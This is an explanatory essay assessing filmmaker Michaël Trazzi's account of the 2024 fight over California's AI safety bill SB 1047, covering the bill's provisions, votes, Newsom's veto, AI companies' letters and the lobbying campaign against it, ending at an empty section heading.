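# Michaël Trazzi and the 2024 fight over California's AI safety bill SB 1047

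## The 2024 fight over SB 1047 and Trazzi's part in it

SB 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February 2024. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. By then it had divided the AI industry and drawn in members of Congress and many people in Hollywood.

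Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher who hosts a podcast called The Inside View, made a documentary about the 2024 fight over SB 1047. A week after the film's release in May 2025, he explained in *Things I Learned Making The SB-1047 Documentary* (Trazzi, 2025) why he thought companies and politicians had taken the sides they did. Several of his explanations concern the motives of living people, and they rest on his word unless letters, bill texts or news reports support them. Judging them requires some knowledge of what the bill contained and where Trazzi stood while others were fighting over it.

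### What the bill required

In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied only to "covered models", those whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and used computing power that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned (further trained) a covered model also came under the bill if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From January 2027, a state agency would have reset the operation thresholds every year, while the dollar thresholds would have risen only with inflation.

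SB 1047 defined "critical harm" to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition covered other harms of similar gravity, but a model's help did not count if an ordinary person could reasonably find it elsewhere.

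Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, write a safety and security protocol, and build the capability for a "full shutdown". The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would shut the model down. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and send one to the state attorney general. Critics called the shutdown duty a kill switch. The duty covered the training run, but it covered the model and its derivatives only if they were "controlled by" the developer. That limit matters for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because the developer doesn't control copies on other people's computers. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) correctly described a duty to be able to turn off models that firms "directly control".

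The bill required the developer, before releasing a model, to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, take reasonable care to install safeguards, and hold it back if an unreasonable risk remained. It called for an outside audit of compliance every year from 2026, an annual statement of compliance signed by a senior officer, and a report of any safety incident within 72 hours. The bill also required firms that rent out very large computing clusters to identify any customer buying enough capacity to train a covered model, a "know your customer" duty like the one banks have.

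The attorney general would enforce the bill. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, that comes to about $10 million and then $30 million. A court could also award damages. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, it would weigh the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with what makers of similar models did. Developers could not stop employees from taking safety concerns to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, or punish them for doing so. The same protection covered contractors and unpaid advisers working on these risks.

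### The two sides and the votes

Trazzi dates Senator Wiener's first conversations about AI safety to March 2023. That September, Wiener put forward an intent bill, a placeholder used to announce a subject and attract allies. He introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and the Senate passed it 32 to 1 on 21 May. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took up the bill on 18 June. Its staff analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), opened with a letter in which current and former employees of frontier AI companies warned of risks as grave as human extinction.

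In August Wiener rewrote much of the bill in response to industry advice. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that follows media law, he dropped a planned state Frontier Model Division and the penalty of perjury. The Observatory dates these changes to 15 August, while LegiScan's *Bill Texts*, which lists the bill's versions, has amended texts dated 19 and 22 August. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed the next day by 30 to 9. Although Wiener had softened the bill, eight more senators voted against it than in May, a sign that opposition had grown over the summer.

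The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California and the youth group Encode Justice. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener's office said the bill also had the support of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whom it called the two most cited AI researchers of all time. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and the former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi also opposed it.

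Business groups asked for a veto on 6 September, three days before the bill formally reached the governor's desk. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Request for Veto* (2024) agreed that AI safety rules were "critical" but objected to nearly all of the bill's: the guarantees it demanded, the know-your-customer (KYC) duty, the kill switch, and liability "regardless of culpability". The last objection is mostly wrong about the final text, which based the main duties on reasonable care. But it has some basis in the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, which has no exception for a developer who was careful but misjudged the risk.

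### Newsom's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected chiefly that the bill selected models by the cost and amount of computation. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so, and that the law would then give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, so a large model doing something trivial would face the same strict standards as one doing something risky. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and he believed the bill's rules were not.

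Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and said a California-only law might well be warranted while Congress did nothing.

Wiener replied that the veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that the governor's office could have raised these criticisms while there was still time to change the text. The complaint about timing is fair if Wiener's account is right. His charge of contradiction is weaker, since a rule can miss small dangerous models and also burden harmless uses of big ones. The bill's text supported Newsom's point about small models. The state agency could lower the operation count but not the $100 million floor, so a cheap model would have stayed outside the law however dangerous it became.

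His point about settings is weaker, because the bill was about weapons, cyberattacks and models acting on their own. If someone asks a general-purpose chatbot for help with a pathogen, the danger comes from what the model can do, even though they aren't using it in a hospital or a power station.

Newsom made no mention of lobbying. Trazzi would later look there for much of his explanation of how the bill died.

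### Trazzi in 2024

By then, Trazzi had been interviewing people about AI risk for some years, including sceptics. In an undated comment on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, he defended an interview with a sceptic as a way to start a constructive dialogue between machine learning researchers and people who work on AI alignment. He added that he had learned from such conversations where the arguments for worry might be wrong or overconfident. His Manifund profile also lists a ten-dollar gift, from around the end of 2024, towards stipends for volunteers of PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI. The gift suggests sympathy with the group but is too small to show much more.

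No post by Trazzi about SB 1047 has surfaced on X, LessWrong or the EA Forum from the months when the legislature was debating it, nor has any reaction from the day of the veto or the weeks just after. The EA Forum's compilation, *All of Michaël Trazzi's Comments + Replies*, includes comments about podcasts, grants and short videos, but nothing on the bill that can be dated to 2024. Old posts on X are hard to search, so this is weak evidence that he said nothing. Still, the campaign would have been easy to join. More than 4,000 people called the governor's office in September to ask him to sign the bill, and over 7,000 signed a petition. After the veto, in *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, the bill's backers asked supporters to say on social media why they were disappointed and to tag Newsom. No record has surfaced of Trazzi doing any of these things.

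Trazzi shot his documentary about the bill in September and October 2024, according to his timeline in Manifund's *SB-1047 Documentary Post-mortem*. It is unclear whether he recorded anything before the veto. He later quoted Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as saying that a single person "is going to make a decision". That wording would fit an interview from the weeks when the bill was awaiting Newsom's signature or veto, but Calvin may have been describing those weeks afterward.

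After the veto, on a date he doesn't give, Trazzi went to what he calls the Veto Party, a gathering in the San Francisco Bay Area to celebrate the result. In May 2025, he wrote that many of the startup founders he met there were "genuinely concerned" about what the bill would do to open-source AI. His attendance doesn't show that he was celebrating, since a filmmaker who wants to understand the winning side has good reason to go to its events.

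Trazzi's first known public statement on the bill came on 28 October 2024, four weeks after the veto. In *Finishing The SB-1047 Documentary*, Trazzi (2024) asked readers of the EA Forum and of Manifund, a site where donors fund individual projects, for money to complete the film. He promised "a balanced view" of supporters and opponents and "impartial analysis", and did not say that he had wanted Newsom to sign. He hoped that legislators in other states would use the film when they considered similar bills. To test its fairness, he proposed polling the interviewees after they had seen it, aiming for an average of at least 7 out of 10 on how well they understood each other's positions. The later Manifund post-mortem measures the film's impact in views, hours watched and screenings, and does not mention the poll.

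By that date Trazzi had done 23 interviews, ten with opponents of the bill, eight with supporters, three with people he placed in between, and two with journalists. The supporters included Wiener and people from all three sponsoring organisations. Although Trazzi interviewed more opponents, he probably spent more time with supporters. All eight supporters sat for between one and three hours each, but only four opponents did, including Dean Ball of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, and the technology writer Timothy B. Lee. The other six opponents, mostly founders and chief executives, got about fifteen minutes each. That adds up to between 8 and 24 hours with supporters and between 5½ and 13½ hours with opponents.

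Trazzi created the in-between group after first listing Charles Foster, an AI scientist at the company Finetune, among the bill's proponents. Foster commented that he would not call himself one, though he did not mind the label for the purposes of the post. Trazzi thanked him and promptly added a category for people who had begun as critics and "ended up somewhat in the middle". By Trazzi's own descriptions, however, all three people in it leaned towards the bill. Foster was slightly supportive of the final version. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, had come to think the bill imperfect but worth passing. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, supported it overall and wished that it went further.

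The quotations that Trazzi chose to break up the appeal favour the same side, even more strongly. Of the seven, five come from supporters, one from Hammond and one from an opponent, Ball. Three are about how the bill ended: Hammond on the signal sent by vetoing a bill that Wiener had already weakened so far, Calvin on the power of one man's beliefs, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz on the people who had gloated online, whom he told to "remember this day, for you will rue it". Ball's quotation is "almost no human creation worth its salt was made from pure thought", which a reader new to the subject would struggle to recognise as an argument against the bill. These opinions are the interviewees' and shouldn't be attributed to Trazzi, but he selected the quotations, and he was writing for readers who were likely to share the regret over the veto.

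At least one donor, Nevin Freeman, noticed the problem. He hoped opponents would clearly state why they had opposed the bill, and thought this would be the hardest part to get right, given the interviews so far. Manifund recommended the film to small donors as a chance to carry a video narrative "beyond our existing ecosystem". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, also funded the film. Its executive director had already called the veto "incredibly disappointing" in *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047* (Aguirre, 2024), and said the companies' lobbying showed that they wanted to be accountable to no one. None of this shows that a donor shaped the film.

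"Chronicler" still describes Trazzi's role in 2024 better than "campaigner" does, because there is no evidence that he joined the debate before Newsom vetoed the bill. He sought out the bill's opponents, went to their party, corrected a label after the man it described complained, and in November showed a rough cut at The Curve, an AI conference. He belonged to a circle that mostly mourned the bill and that funded his work, and he had far easier access to its leaders than to those of the other side. His later claims about what went on inside companies and congressional offices that summer are therefore an account he pieced together afterwards, largely from the bill's defeated supporters.

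## Trazzi's explanation of the AI companies' positions

Trazzi wrote in May 2025 that AI companies had supported or opposed SB 1047 "for non-obvious reasons". He gave most of those reasons in a line or two, without naming his sources. Anthropic and OpenAI had explained their positions in letters in the summer of 2024, and the drafts of the bill show what critics were objecting to at each stage. The letters and drafts are enough to test most of his claims, though they reveal little about private conversations between companies and their investors.

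### Anthropic

Trazzi described Anthropic as "stuck between Amazon & employees". He said that employees who cared about safety wanted to support the bill, while Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, was worried about the know-your-customer (KYC) requirement. By his account, Anthropic ended up "somewhat in the middle" to please both.

Amazon rents out computing power on a very large scale, so the requirement would have meant substantial work for it. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's (2024) summary of the early version, the operator of a large cluster would have had to identify big customers, ask what they wanted the machines for, check every year whether they meant to deploy a covered model, keep records for seven years, and be able to shut everything down in an emergency.

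Anthropic did ask legislators to delete this section. In its Support if Amended letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that the KYC rules duplicated federal ones and were unrelated to developer safety. It also asked to delete a section that would have required cloud companies and model developers to publish uniform prices. Two of the letter's six main requests would have relieved Amazon of obligations, which fits Trazzi's story. But Anthropic sells access to its own models, so it had its own reason to dislike the pricing rules. The California Chamber of Commerce also complained about the KYC duty, so a company could object to it without prompting from Amazon.

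Most of the July letter is about enforcement. Anthropic's main complaint was that the state could sue a developer over an inadequate safety plan before any harm had occurred, at a time when nobody knew which precautions worked. Anthropic's own safety policy was less than a year old, and applying it to a product launch for the first time had revealed many ambiguities. Anthropic proposed that companies write and publish their own plans. The state would step in early only if a company had no plan, ignored its plan or lied about it, or if a catastrophe was imminent. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care.

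Anthropic also wanted to drop the planned Frontier Model Division, and Wiener told the Lawfare podcast that he was "not wedded" to it. The company promised to support the bill if legislators made all of its changes, but said it "may or may not" do so if they made only some.

After the bill was amended, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom on 21 August, in a letter signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the new version was about halfway between the original bill and the one it had asked for. Amodei believed that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said the company was not certain. He again put enforcement first among his concerns, saying that the rules for auditors were ambiguous and that the attorney general could still seek court orders before any harm had happened. He listed the KYC duty last, under "miscellaneous other issues", and thought the burden would probably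 be manageable if the state was sensible about it.

This sequence fits poorly with Trazzi's explanation. The KYC duty was still in the bill in August, yet Anthropic had moved from withholding its support to hesitantly supporting the bill after Wiener narrowed the enforcement powers. Amazon's concern, if it mattered, can explain at most why Anthropic did not support the bill more strongly.

Anthropic stopped short of endorsing the bill. Its July letter had "SUPPORT IF AMENDED" in the subject line, but the subject line of Amodei's letter gave only the bill's number and author. OpenAI's letter, sent the same day as Amodei's, had "OPPOSE" in the subject line. Critics of Anthropic later argued that letters to a California governor normally state a position in the subject line, and that Anthropic had therefore not supported the bill at all. That argument gives too little weight to what Amodei wrote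 about costs and benefits, but he probably left out a position deliberately, since Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said when he published the letter that it was not an endorsement. A year later, Anthropic (2025) explicitly announced that it was "endorsing" SB 53, another California AI bill.

The record confirms that Anthropic took a middle position, but Trazzi's explanation for it is plausible rather than supported. Neither letter mentions Amazon or the views of Anthropic's staff, and no statement by Amazon about the KYC duty has surfaced. This silence is only weak evidence against him, because a company is unlikely to tell a governor that an investor had pressured it. The bigger problem is that he leaves out the dispute over enforcement, which could have led Anthropic to a middle position without pressure from anyone.

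### OpenAI and Microsoft

Trazzi notes that OpenAI opposed the bill even though Microsoft, its largest investor, did not. He doesn't explain why either company acted as it did.

Jason Kwon (2024), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave the company's reasons in a letter to Wiener on 21 August. He argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI because it affects national security and competition with China. He wrote that federal agencies employ the experts on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and that states competing for these few people would spread them too thin. He also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that companies and engineers might leave California. In his view, states could still deal with narrower subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

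Kwon objected to who would make and enforce the rules. He didn't name any test, report or safeguard that OpenAI would find too expensive or impossible to carry out.

Wiener replied that the bill asked large labs only to do the safety testing they had already promised. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California's AI Safety Bill*, he agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter but doubted that it would. That same week, he told Bloomberg TV that Congress had repeatedly failed to deal with data privacy, social media and net neutrality, Hetzner (2024) reported in *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*.

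William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI because they no longer trusted it to develop AI safely, also answered Kwon. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), they wrote that the federal proposals Kwon had cited would neither protect whistleblowers nor stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. They added that if Congress did pass a serious law, it could override California's. They called the fear of an exodus contrived, because OpenAI had made the same prediction about the European Union's AI Act and it had not come true. Leaving would not exempt a company from the bill, they argued, since it applied to any developer doing business in California. They contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had raised specific concerns, asked for changes and then judged the result.

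Their point about Congress is good because a state law that Congress can replace does little to obstruct federal policy. That point doesn't address Kwon's worry about scarce experts, but the bill left most of the testing to developers and their auditors, so California would not have needed to hire many of them.

Saunders and Kokotajlo went further, writing that OpenAI's complaints did not seem to be in good faith, given how often its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called for regulation. That claim is much harder to establish. In the same month, OpenAI backed another California bill, on labelling AI-generated content, despite wanting federal rules. The two positions are at least consistent on paper, since Kwon had explicitly left deepfakes to the states.

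Trazzi's statement that Microsoft didn't oppose SB 1047 is plausible. No letter from Microsoft for or against the bill has surfaced, and Axios did not include the company among the large companies that opposed it.

It also makes his account of Anthropic less convincing. Microsoft rents out large computing clusters too, so the KYC duty would have burdened it much as it would have burdened Amazon. If Microsoft could accept the duty, it is less clear that Amazon would have fought it. And if OpenAI opposed a bill that Microsoft, its largest investor, did not oppose, then investors did not simply decide what AI companies said. Amazon may have cared more or pushed harder, but Trazzi offers no evidence of that.

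### Elon Musk

Trazzi writes that Musk, "representing xAI", supported the bill through his connection to Dan Hendrycks. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and was an adviser to xAI, Musk's AI company. The center's political arm co-sponsored the bill, as the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* acknowledges. Hendrycks therefore had good reason to want Musk's support and was well placed to ask for it.

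Musk gave a different explanation. He posted on 26 August that this was "a tough call" and would upset some people, but that California should probably pass the bill. He said he had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years, as he would for any technology that might endanger the public. He mentioned neither Hendrycks nor xAI in the post.

Evidence suggests that Musk's concern predated the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed him among the signatories of a March 2023 open letter calling for AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. He signed it almost a year before Wiener introduced SB 1047, and its proposal was far more drastic than the bill.

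Rivalry could also have played a part. Musk co-founded OpenAI, fell out with Altman and, as Hetzner noted, sued the company twice. He came out for the bill five days after OpenAI came out against it. But the bill would probably have applied to his own company, xAI, which had just opened a large computing cluster in Memphis.

Hendrycks may well have explained the bill to Musk or asked him to speak up in the last week of the session, but no document shows that he did, so the claim is unsupported. If Trazzi means that Musk would not have favoured the bill without Hendrycks, Musk's history makes that unlikely.

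### The $100 million threshold

Trazzi's account of which models the bill covered is better supported. He says an early version would have covered "more and more models, not just the frontier" as effective compute became cheaper. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method trains an equally good model with half the operations, the same hardware provides twice the effective compute.

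The bill as introduced in February, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks. By April, the amended text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), had made this comparison more precise. It included any model trained with enough computing power to match or beat a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", so the standard would have stayed at the 2024 level as the technology improved.

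On 5 June, the California Legislature amended the bill to drop the performance test and add a $100 million minimum, which the final bill kept alongside the operation count.

A made-up example shows the difference. Suppose training a model with just over 10^26 operations cost $120 million in 2024. That figure is realistic, since Akin Gump's *California Introduces Senate Bill 1047* (2024) put the cost at over $100 million and Asterisk's *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* gave a range from tens to hundreds of millions. Suppose also that by 2027 the price per operation has halved and better algorithms need only an eighth of the operations for the same performance. Matching the 2024 model would then cost $120 million × 1/2 × 1/8, or $7.5 million.

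| Model trained in 2027 (illustration) | Operations | Cost | April text | June text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performs as well as the 2024 model | 1.25 × 10^25 | $7.5 million | Covered | Not covered |
| Uses as many operations as the 2024 model | just over 10^26 | $60 million | Covered | Not covered |
| New frontier model | 10^27 | $600 million | Covered | Covered |

Many startups could afford the $7.5 million model, so Trazzi is right that the early definition would have applied well beyond the frontier. But the consequences would have been milder than the table suggests. The April text offered a "limited duty exemption" to a model that scored lower than another exempt model and was no more capable in general. Once one developer had shown that a model of the 2024 standard was safe, makers of weaker models could have avoided most of the duties by citing it. They would still have had to certify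 under penalty of perjury that their models qualified, which a small company might reasonably have found alarming.

Trazzi also says that the spreading coverage led to the June amendment. Wiener gave a similar explanation in July 2024, saying he had added the $100 million minimum to avoid accidentally including startups.

He doesn't mention that the new cost floor exempted cheap models as capable as the best models of 2024, which the old performance test would have covered. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection saw this in June and warned that legislators might one day have to pass another law to change the cost figure. Newsom later gave a similar gap as a main reason for his veto. Keeping the old test would have met only part of his objection, because it measured general performance and he was also worried about small, specialised models. Still, to reassure startups,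 Wiener had removed the part of the bill that came closest to addressing the problem.

### Meta, open-weight models and the kill switch

Critics said that SB 1047 would make Meta stop publishing the trained parameters of its Llama models. Trazzi agrees that the bill would have discouraged Meta from releasing such open-weight models, because its reasonable care clauses increased Meta's liability. But he says that critics were wrong to claim that the bill required kill switches on these models, both when they first said it and "especially" after later amendments.

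Meta was the developer with the most to lose. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, written in May 2024, found that the only open model near the threshold was a 400-billion-parameter Llama that Meta was planning. The duties would have fallen on Meta, not on the people who adapted its models, as the bill's backers stressed in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*. Meta can't watch for misuse or cut off a user once people have downloaded the parameters, whereas a company that runs its model on its own servers can do both.

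In June, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amendments that kept the original developer responsible for a modified copy until someone had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power needed to train a covered model. But the staff doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety across that range of fine-tuning. OpenAI said that its models' behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the staff put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or fragments of text. That is about one 65-millionth of the 13 trillion tokens on which, according to leaked figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4.

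The final bill required developers to take reasonable care, which is much less than a guarantee. Anthropic also argued that the bill clarified existing tort law, so some of this liability may have existed already. But Amodei saw a benefit in having developers share responsibility for foreseeable misuse by others, since this would push them to prevent it. If a developer can't prevent misuse after releasing a model, the obvious way to limit its liability is not to release the model. Trazzi's concession is correct, though the effect would have been limited to the very largest models. Yann LeCun, Meta's best-known AI scientist, exaggerated when he wrote in July 2024 that the bill "would essentially kill open source AI".

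The kill-switch dispute is about the definition of "full shutdown". The bill as introduced required a developer to be able to stop a covered model, "including all copies and derivative models", on all computers in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". It didn't specify which person, so a literal reading could require the developer to be able to switch off a copy on a stranger's computer. No developer of an open-weight model could do this. The duty lapsed if the developer determined that the model had no hazardous capability, but for any other open-weight model the literal reading amounted to a ban.

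The drafters probably intended a narrower reading. The bill gave shutdown duties to the operators of computing clusters as well as to developers, so "a person" may have been a careless way of referring to both. The June amendment supports this, because it replaced the phrase with "a nonderivative model developer or a person that operates a computing cluster". At least one early reader assumed the narrower reading and complained that a shutdown limited to one's own machines would be useless in a real emergency. Wiener said in July that he had never intended the duty to apply to copies outside a developer's control.

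Critics could also take the term "kill switch" from other people's descriptions of the bill. The law firm Benesch used it a week after the bill appeared, in the headline of *California Senator Scott Wiener Introduced New Bill* (2024). In April, the staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee described the duty as "a full shutdown or a 'kill switch'", although they didn't say that it applied to downloaded copies.

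The June text also exempted models obtained under a licence that was neither discretionary nor separately negotiated, meaning a standard licence open to anyone, as is usual for open-weight models. The Chamber of Commerce called the exemption insufficient and, with some justification, hard to interpret. The Assembly committee then proposed the simpler "controlled by" wording, which stayed in the final bill. Its staff wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy".

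Trazzi is right that anyone who claimed in July or later that SB 1047 would put kill switches on downloaded models was wrong. He is too hard, though, on those who warned of this between February and early June. They may have misread Wiener's intent, but his text allowed their reading, and he changed it after they complained.

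## Trazzi's explanation of the campaign against the bill

Trazzi traced the main arguments against SB 1047 back to a16z. He wrote in May 2025 that Fei-Fei Li, then members of Congress, and finally Nancy Pelosi appeared to have repeated the firm's talking points. Li is a Stanford computer scientist whom the press often calls the "godmother of AI". If Trazzi is right, Newsom repeatedly heard a16z's arguments from people who seemed independent of the firm.

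### From a16z to Pelosi

On 19 June, a16z partner Anjney Midha (2024) made the firm's case against the bill in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*. He wanted "zero liability at the model layer" and thought the state should pursue people who misuse AI. He compared the bill to making carmakers pay for accidents caused by drivers who had modified their cars. He predicted that startups would leave and that legal risk would crush open-source research in the United States. He asked Californians to phone their Assembly members and urge a no vote.

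Midha also warned that as algorithms improved, the threshold of 10^26 operations would cover more and more small developers. Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because a startup that matches an older model with fewer operations falls further below the threshold. His warning would have applied to the old performance test, which legislators had removed two weeks earlier.

On 2 August, a16z (2024) sent Wiener a longer letter, disclosing that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI companies. The firm objected to the penalty of perjury, the lack of agreed safety benchmarks, and a kill switch that hackers might exploit. It also argued that the $100 million threshold would not protect startups, because several had raised more than that. Here the firm confused the money a company raises with what it spends on computing power to train one model. But it was right that the bill then set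 no minimum cost for fine-tuned models, and the final version added a minimum of $10 million.

Four days later, Li argued in Fortune (*‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, 2024) that the bill would hurt universities, "little tech" and the open-source community. She wrote that developers would hesitate to build on programs that someone else could switch off, and that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes. She also complained that no developer could predict every use of a model. Gary Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that none would have to, since the bill required only reasonable safeguards against a few extreme harms. Li acknowledged that university models were still too small to fall under the bill, so her warning of a "death knell" for academic AI depended on companies no longer sharing their models, or on universities receiving far more money.

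Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August, the day after Li's article (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). On 15 August, she and seven other California Democrats in the House urged Newsom to veto the bill. Pelosi joined them within days, calling the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" (Fortune, 2024).

| Argument against the bill | a16z, June and August | Li, 6 August | Lofgren, 7 August |
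|---|---|---|---|
| It harms open-source AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It makes developers liable for other people's misuse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It requires a kill switch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Its thresholds are arbitrary | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safety testing lacks agreed standards | Yes | No | Yes |
| Companies will leave California | Yes | No | Yes |
| It ignores deepfakes and discrimination or bias | No | Yes | Yes |
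| It threatens developers with criminal charges | Yes | No | No |

As Trazzi noticed, a16z, Li and Lofgren made some of the same arguments, but the overlap doesn't follow a simple chain from a16z to Li to Lofgren. Lofgren shared two arguments with a16z that Li had not made, and one with Li that a16z had not made. She may have drawn on both a16z and Li, or on neither.

Neither Li nor Lofgren cited a16z, and Lofgren did not cite Li, but there are two small links in the wording and footnotes. Li put "little tech" in quotation marks. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* described this as the cause that venture capitalists such as a16z co-founder Marc Andreessen said they were defending. Li probably took the phrase from their campaign, directly or at second hand. Lofgren and a16z also cited the same Verge article about Meta's decision to keep a new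 model out of Europe. This is weak evidence of a connection, because the article was recent news and useful to anyone arguing that regulation drives AI companies away.

The later steps are better documented. The magazine Jacobin, as quoted on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reported that the House Democrats' letter and Pelosi's statement both prominently cited Li's article. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice told the House members that Pelosi had repeated many of their points and that their arguments echoed those of industry. So Li influenced the public arguments of the House members and Pelosi, but a16z's influence on Li and Lofgren is an inference.

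Trazzi's account also gives a16z too much credit as the origin of the arguments. Dean Ball had already argued in early 2024, in Hyperdimensional's *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, that the bill could make it impractical to release future open foundation models, would cover startups, and exposed developers to perjury charges. a16z made all three points in June. Alexander, whose account came from anonymous supporters of the bill, called a16z's campaign dishonest but thought the firm was only one of several major players, and perhaps not the most politically influential.

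The House members also had their own reasons. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the Assembly's Speaker on 19 August that the science committee had held fifteen hearings since 2019 in which AI risks were a major focus. They preferred to prevent chemical, biological and nuclear attacks through federal controls on the physical tools needed to make the weapons. They argued that California could not stop someone in another state from publishing a dangerous model that Californians could then download. They also praised the bill's whistleblower protections and new public reporting duties, which suggests that they were not just repeating a16z's case. Their staff consulted venture capitalists, among many others, but the members did not name any firm.

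Still, some of their claims were wrong. Lofgren wrote that the bill required developers to follow federal testing guidance that did not yet exist. Gandhi answered that the bill did not require this and that the federal standards agency had published detailed recommendations in July.

### The conflicts of interest

Li's conflict of interest is the best supported of those Trazzi lists. Her startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million by the time of the veto, according to Fortune (2024), and Jacobin reported that a16z was among its backers. Li mentioned neither the company nor the investor in her article, and readers deserved to know about both. The omission matters more because Newsom chose her to lead the group that would advise him on new rules. But the omission doesn't show that she wrote for her investor's benefit. Much of her article is about students and public research, and she had been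 urging President Biden to invest in AI education and research with a "moonshot mentality".

Trazzi explains Lofgren's opposition by saying that her daughter works on Google's legal team and that Google opposed the bill. Google did oppose it, but no other source for the daughter's job has surfaced. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece, describes Google as a major donor to Lofgren and to two others who signed the House letter, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna. All three also represented districts in or around Silicon Valley. These ties are a more ordinary reason why any of them might have sided with the technology industry.

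Trazzi first says that Pelosi held a long position in Nvidia, so she would profit if its shares rose. Nathan Labenz mentioned her buying Nvidia in *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*, a late August 2024 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, and Alexander described her portfolio as weighted towards AI. Neither gave the size of the holding. It is also unclear how the bill would have hurt Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI developers use. The bill did not limit how many chips a developer could buy, and testing models also takes computing power.

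His second point is that "mainstream outlets" had reported that Pelosi's daughter Christine was running against Wiener for her mother's seat, and that this was motivating Pelosi. In August 2024 Fortune, citing Politico, reported only that Wiener was interested in the seat and could one day face Christine Pelosi for it. Alexander repeated a claim by unnamed insiders that Nancy Pelosi was running a "shadow campaign" against Wiener. She could plausibly have wanted to deny a rival a famous victory, but only those insiders connect that motive to anything she did.

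The entry for Newsom is the weakest. Trazzi originally wrote that Newsom is a second cousin twice removed of the musician Joanna Newsom. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, asked in a comment why this was a conflict of interest. Trazzi replied that he had copied it from his source by mistake, and removed it. He still mentions that Newsom's aunt Barbara was once married to Ron Pelosi, Nancy Pelosi's brother-in-law, but doesn't explain how that marriage gave Newsom any interest in the bill.

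Supporters of the bill had more relevant information about Newsom. Astral Codex Ten reports that the investor Ron Conway gave $200,000 to help Newsom survive a 2021 recall campaign, and apparently lobbied against SB 1047. Transformer adds that a16z hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Newsom, as a lobbyist. Both accounts are partisan. They connect Newsom to people who wanted a veto, but neither proves why he vetoed the bill.

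### Washington's intervention

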